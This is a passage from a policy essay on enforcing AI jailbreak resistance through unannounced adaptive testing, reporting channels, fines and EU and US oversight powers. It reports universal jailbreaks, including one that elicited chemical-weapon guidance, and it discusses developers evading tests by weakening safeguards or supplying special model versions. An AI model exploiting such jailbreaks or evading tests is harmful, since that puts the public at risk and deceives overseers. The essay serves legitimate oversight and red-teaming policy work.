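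Outside researchers can add to these tests, but often have nowhere to report what they find. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including an answer about building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason companies don't respond, since a written record could later help prove that the company knew of the danger.

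Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would accept reports all year, warn every affected company, and publish how long each took to fix the problem. A regulator could use those times as a second measure of safety, but would still need its own tests because volunteers choose what to attack and may ignore less popular models.

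### Legal protection for testers

A tester who tries to get harmful answers usually breaks the company's terms of use. Many companies promise not to pursue people who report security flaws, but the promise often excludes jailbreaks. Researchers who join the main bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all findings.

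Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models, so he has an interest in better terms for testers. But looser terms are possible. Under Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks, anyone can report a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once Anthropic has agreed to the timing.

A mandate would need to go further for official testers. It should let them use accounts that do not reveal who they are and protect them from lawsuits over the terms of use. No private agreement should stop them from reporting to the government. Testers would also need clear rules for storing dangerous answers. The protection should cover only people the regulator has authorised, because otherwise anyone caught misusing a model could claim to have been testing it.

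### Whether a fine would deter

To deter a developer from weakening its safeguards outside tests, the expected fine has to exceed what the developer gains, as in Lazear's comparison for speeding drivers.

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Act has no pass rate for jailbreaks, but if a future rule set one with the same maximum fine, a developer with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined up to €150 million. Weaker safeguards might gain that developer €12 million a year by saving computing power and keeping customers who dislike refusals.

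If the regulator announces its yearly test, the developer can restore its safeguards in time, and perhaps only a whistleblower would expose the lapse. Four unannounced tests, each with a 10% chance of finding the lapse, would have about a 34% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.9⁴).

| Testing | Chance of detection | Fine | Expected fine | More than the €12 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
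| One announced test | 1% | €150 million | €1.5 million | No |
| Four unannounced tests | 34% | €150 million | €52 million | Yes |
| Four unannounced tests | 34% | €20 million | €6.9 million | No |

Surprise therefore isn't enough if the regulator rarely imposes large fines. With these tests, the fine would have to exceed about €35 million. The regulator should also publish how many tests it performs, but not when it performs them, so that developers take the risk seriously.

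Losing the right to sell a product can hurt a company more than a fine. In June 2026, according to the think tank Center for a New American Security's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials learned that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut off all public access. Volkswagen admitted its cheating only after US regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. But officials may hesitate to cut off a product that millions of people use, so they also need smaller penalties.

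### Results that depend on the tester

An adaptive attack may succeed only because the attacker is unusually good, whereas a dynamometer gives about the same reading whoever operates it. Nasr and colleagues note that human testers differ in strength, and Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". Two companies with equally good safeguards could get different verdicts because they had different testers.

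Differences in testers' skill make a pass much harder to interpret than a failure. Once a tester has found a jailbreak, other people can repeat it and see the harmful answer, however much talent it took to find. A pass shows only that particular people did not find a jailbreak within a particular budget. The certificate should therefore state what happened, for example that two qualified teams each spent 40 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

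The reference system can correct for some of the difference in skill between teams. If one team takes two hours to break the reference system and ten to break a new one, and a slower team takes six hours and thirty hours respectively, both take five times as long on the new system. The ratios won't always match this closely, since testers specialise, but comparing several teams would show how much they vary. Repeating the test on the reference system each year would also show whether testers had become faster.

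Automated attacks would make results easier to repeat. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A regulator could run the same program, with the same computing budget, on every system. But a program that never changed would eventually become another fixed test, so people would have to update it and look for weaknesses it missed.

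### Fair notice

Secret tests seem to deny developers the certainty that the *Chrysler* court wanted for carmakers. A company might spend heavily on safeguards and then fail the test because of an attack nobody had told it to expect.

The regulator can keep its prompts secret and still publish the standard. Developers could know the subjects, the budget, the definition of a harmful answer and the penalty for each level of severity. They could then hire testers to try the same kind of jailbreak before release. Europe's on-road emissions test already works this way, with public limits on temperature and driving style but no fixed trip.

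Some uncertainty about the result would remain, and reducing it could be expensive. Suppose a tester is equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in every hour of work and would need 50 hours on average. With a 40-hour budget, the tester has about a 55% chance of success (1 − e^(−40/50)). For a 95% chance of passing, the developer would need safeguards that take about 780 hours to break on average, nearly 20 times the tester's budget.

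A heavy fine for a first failure would be unfair, because failing is partly bad luck. A regulator could instead order the developer to fix the problem within a set time, then test again. It could keep large fines for developers that ignore the order, hide a known jailbreak or deploy weaker safeguards than they submitted for testing.

The alternative may also give less notice than secret tests would. When the US government acted against Claude Fable 5, the industry had no agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and Anthropic published its draft scale only afterwards.

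### One success is enough

Averages suit exhaust emissions better than jailbreaks, because one successful jailbreak may give an attacker everything they need, and they can publish it for others to use. On this view, borrowing a pass rate from emissions law is a mistake, since a model that resists 99% of attacks may still be dangerous.

The objection is right about average scores. Suppose testers make 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and succeed in 40 of the 2,000 attempts. The attack success rate is 2% whether the successes all concern two requests or are spread over 40. But the model withstood all 20 attempts on 98 requests in the first case and on only 60 in the second.

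OpenAI uses a measure that captures this difference. A model gets credit only if it withstands every attempt within the attacker's budget, and the results show how this changes as the budget grows. A law could set its limit in the same way. Emissions law has also gone beyond averages by setting a not-to-exceed limit for American truck engines.

Many kinds of misuse require more than one answer from a model. OpenAI expects that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated, tailored help over several steps, which is a reason to test for universal jailbreaks instead of single harmful answers. That reasoning is convenient for a company whose model sometimes gives such answers, and it is weaker for cyberattacks, where one working program can do great damage.

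The budget should also allow for many people attacking the model. If 2,000 people each spend ten minutes on a new model, they put in more than 330 hours in total, and only one has to succeed and post the result. Most would be less skilled than the UK institute's experts, but a test based on a single attacker working for an afternoon would still be too easy. Testing can establish roughly how much work an attacker needs, though no budget can prove that a system is safe from everyone. Tests after release can measure how quickly the developer fixes weaknesses.

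### Existing powers in Europe and Britain

The EU comes closest to having the legal power for such tests. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model either when the information it has requested from the company is not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The evaluation power has applied since 2 August 2026.

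According to the text in Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. So the company knows that a test is coming. But if the Commission obtained access for six months, it could keep the prompts and test dates secret and use adaptive attackers throughout. It is less clear whether Article 92 would also protect experts who used ordinary accounts without identifying themselves. Without such accounts, the Commission could not rule out that the company had prepared a special version of the model for it.

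The Commission's detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover the choice of experts and the technical means of access, and let companies see the file and reply in writing to preliminary findings. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would have let the Commission demand model weights and access to the computers that run a model. Such access could help experts check which model customers receive. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to investigate, but it sets no schedule of routine tests like the one EU countries must follow for cars.

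The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for outside evaluators. The company being evaluated arranges the evaluators' work, so the code is a weak basis for surprise tests.

The UK AI Security Institute has experienced testers. However, it cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. This reliance gives the institute reason to be careful about unannounced testing.

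### American commitments and embedded assessors

The order against Claude Fable 5 showed that the US government can act on a jailbreak, but researchers at other companies had found the jailbreak, and the order did not set up a testing programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic has since promised selected government partners earlier access to some future models. Early access lets officials find problems before the public can exploit them, but it does not let them check what customers get later.

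Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The standards could ask auditors to test from ordinary accounts on dates the auditors choose. Otherwise, the auditors might review only paperwork. Because the companies will hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there, someone else should re-check a random share of the results.

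Anthropic's severity scale could support unannounced tests, though it gives no one the right to run them. Developers could use it to see in advance how a regulator would grade a jailbreak. The scale would first have to cover more than cyberattacks, and someone other than the developer would have to do the grading.

A newer arrangement is to embed outside assessors in AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

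The companies know who these assessors are and expect their visits. But people who are inside for months can look at different things on different days, and may be able to see records that customers can't. A regulator could have outside testers attack from ordinary accounts, then give the embedded assessors a list of those accounts. The assessors could check whether the accounts had received the same model, filters and instructions as everyone else's. Both companies would have to agree to add this to the assessors' work, because the arrangements are voluntary.
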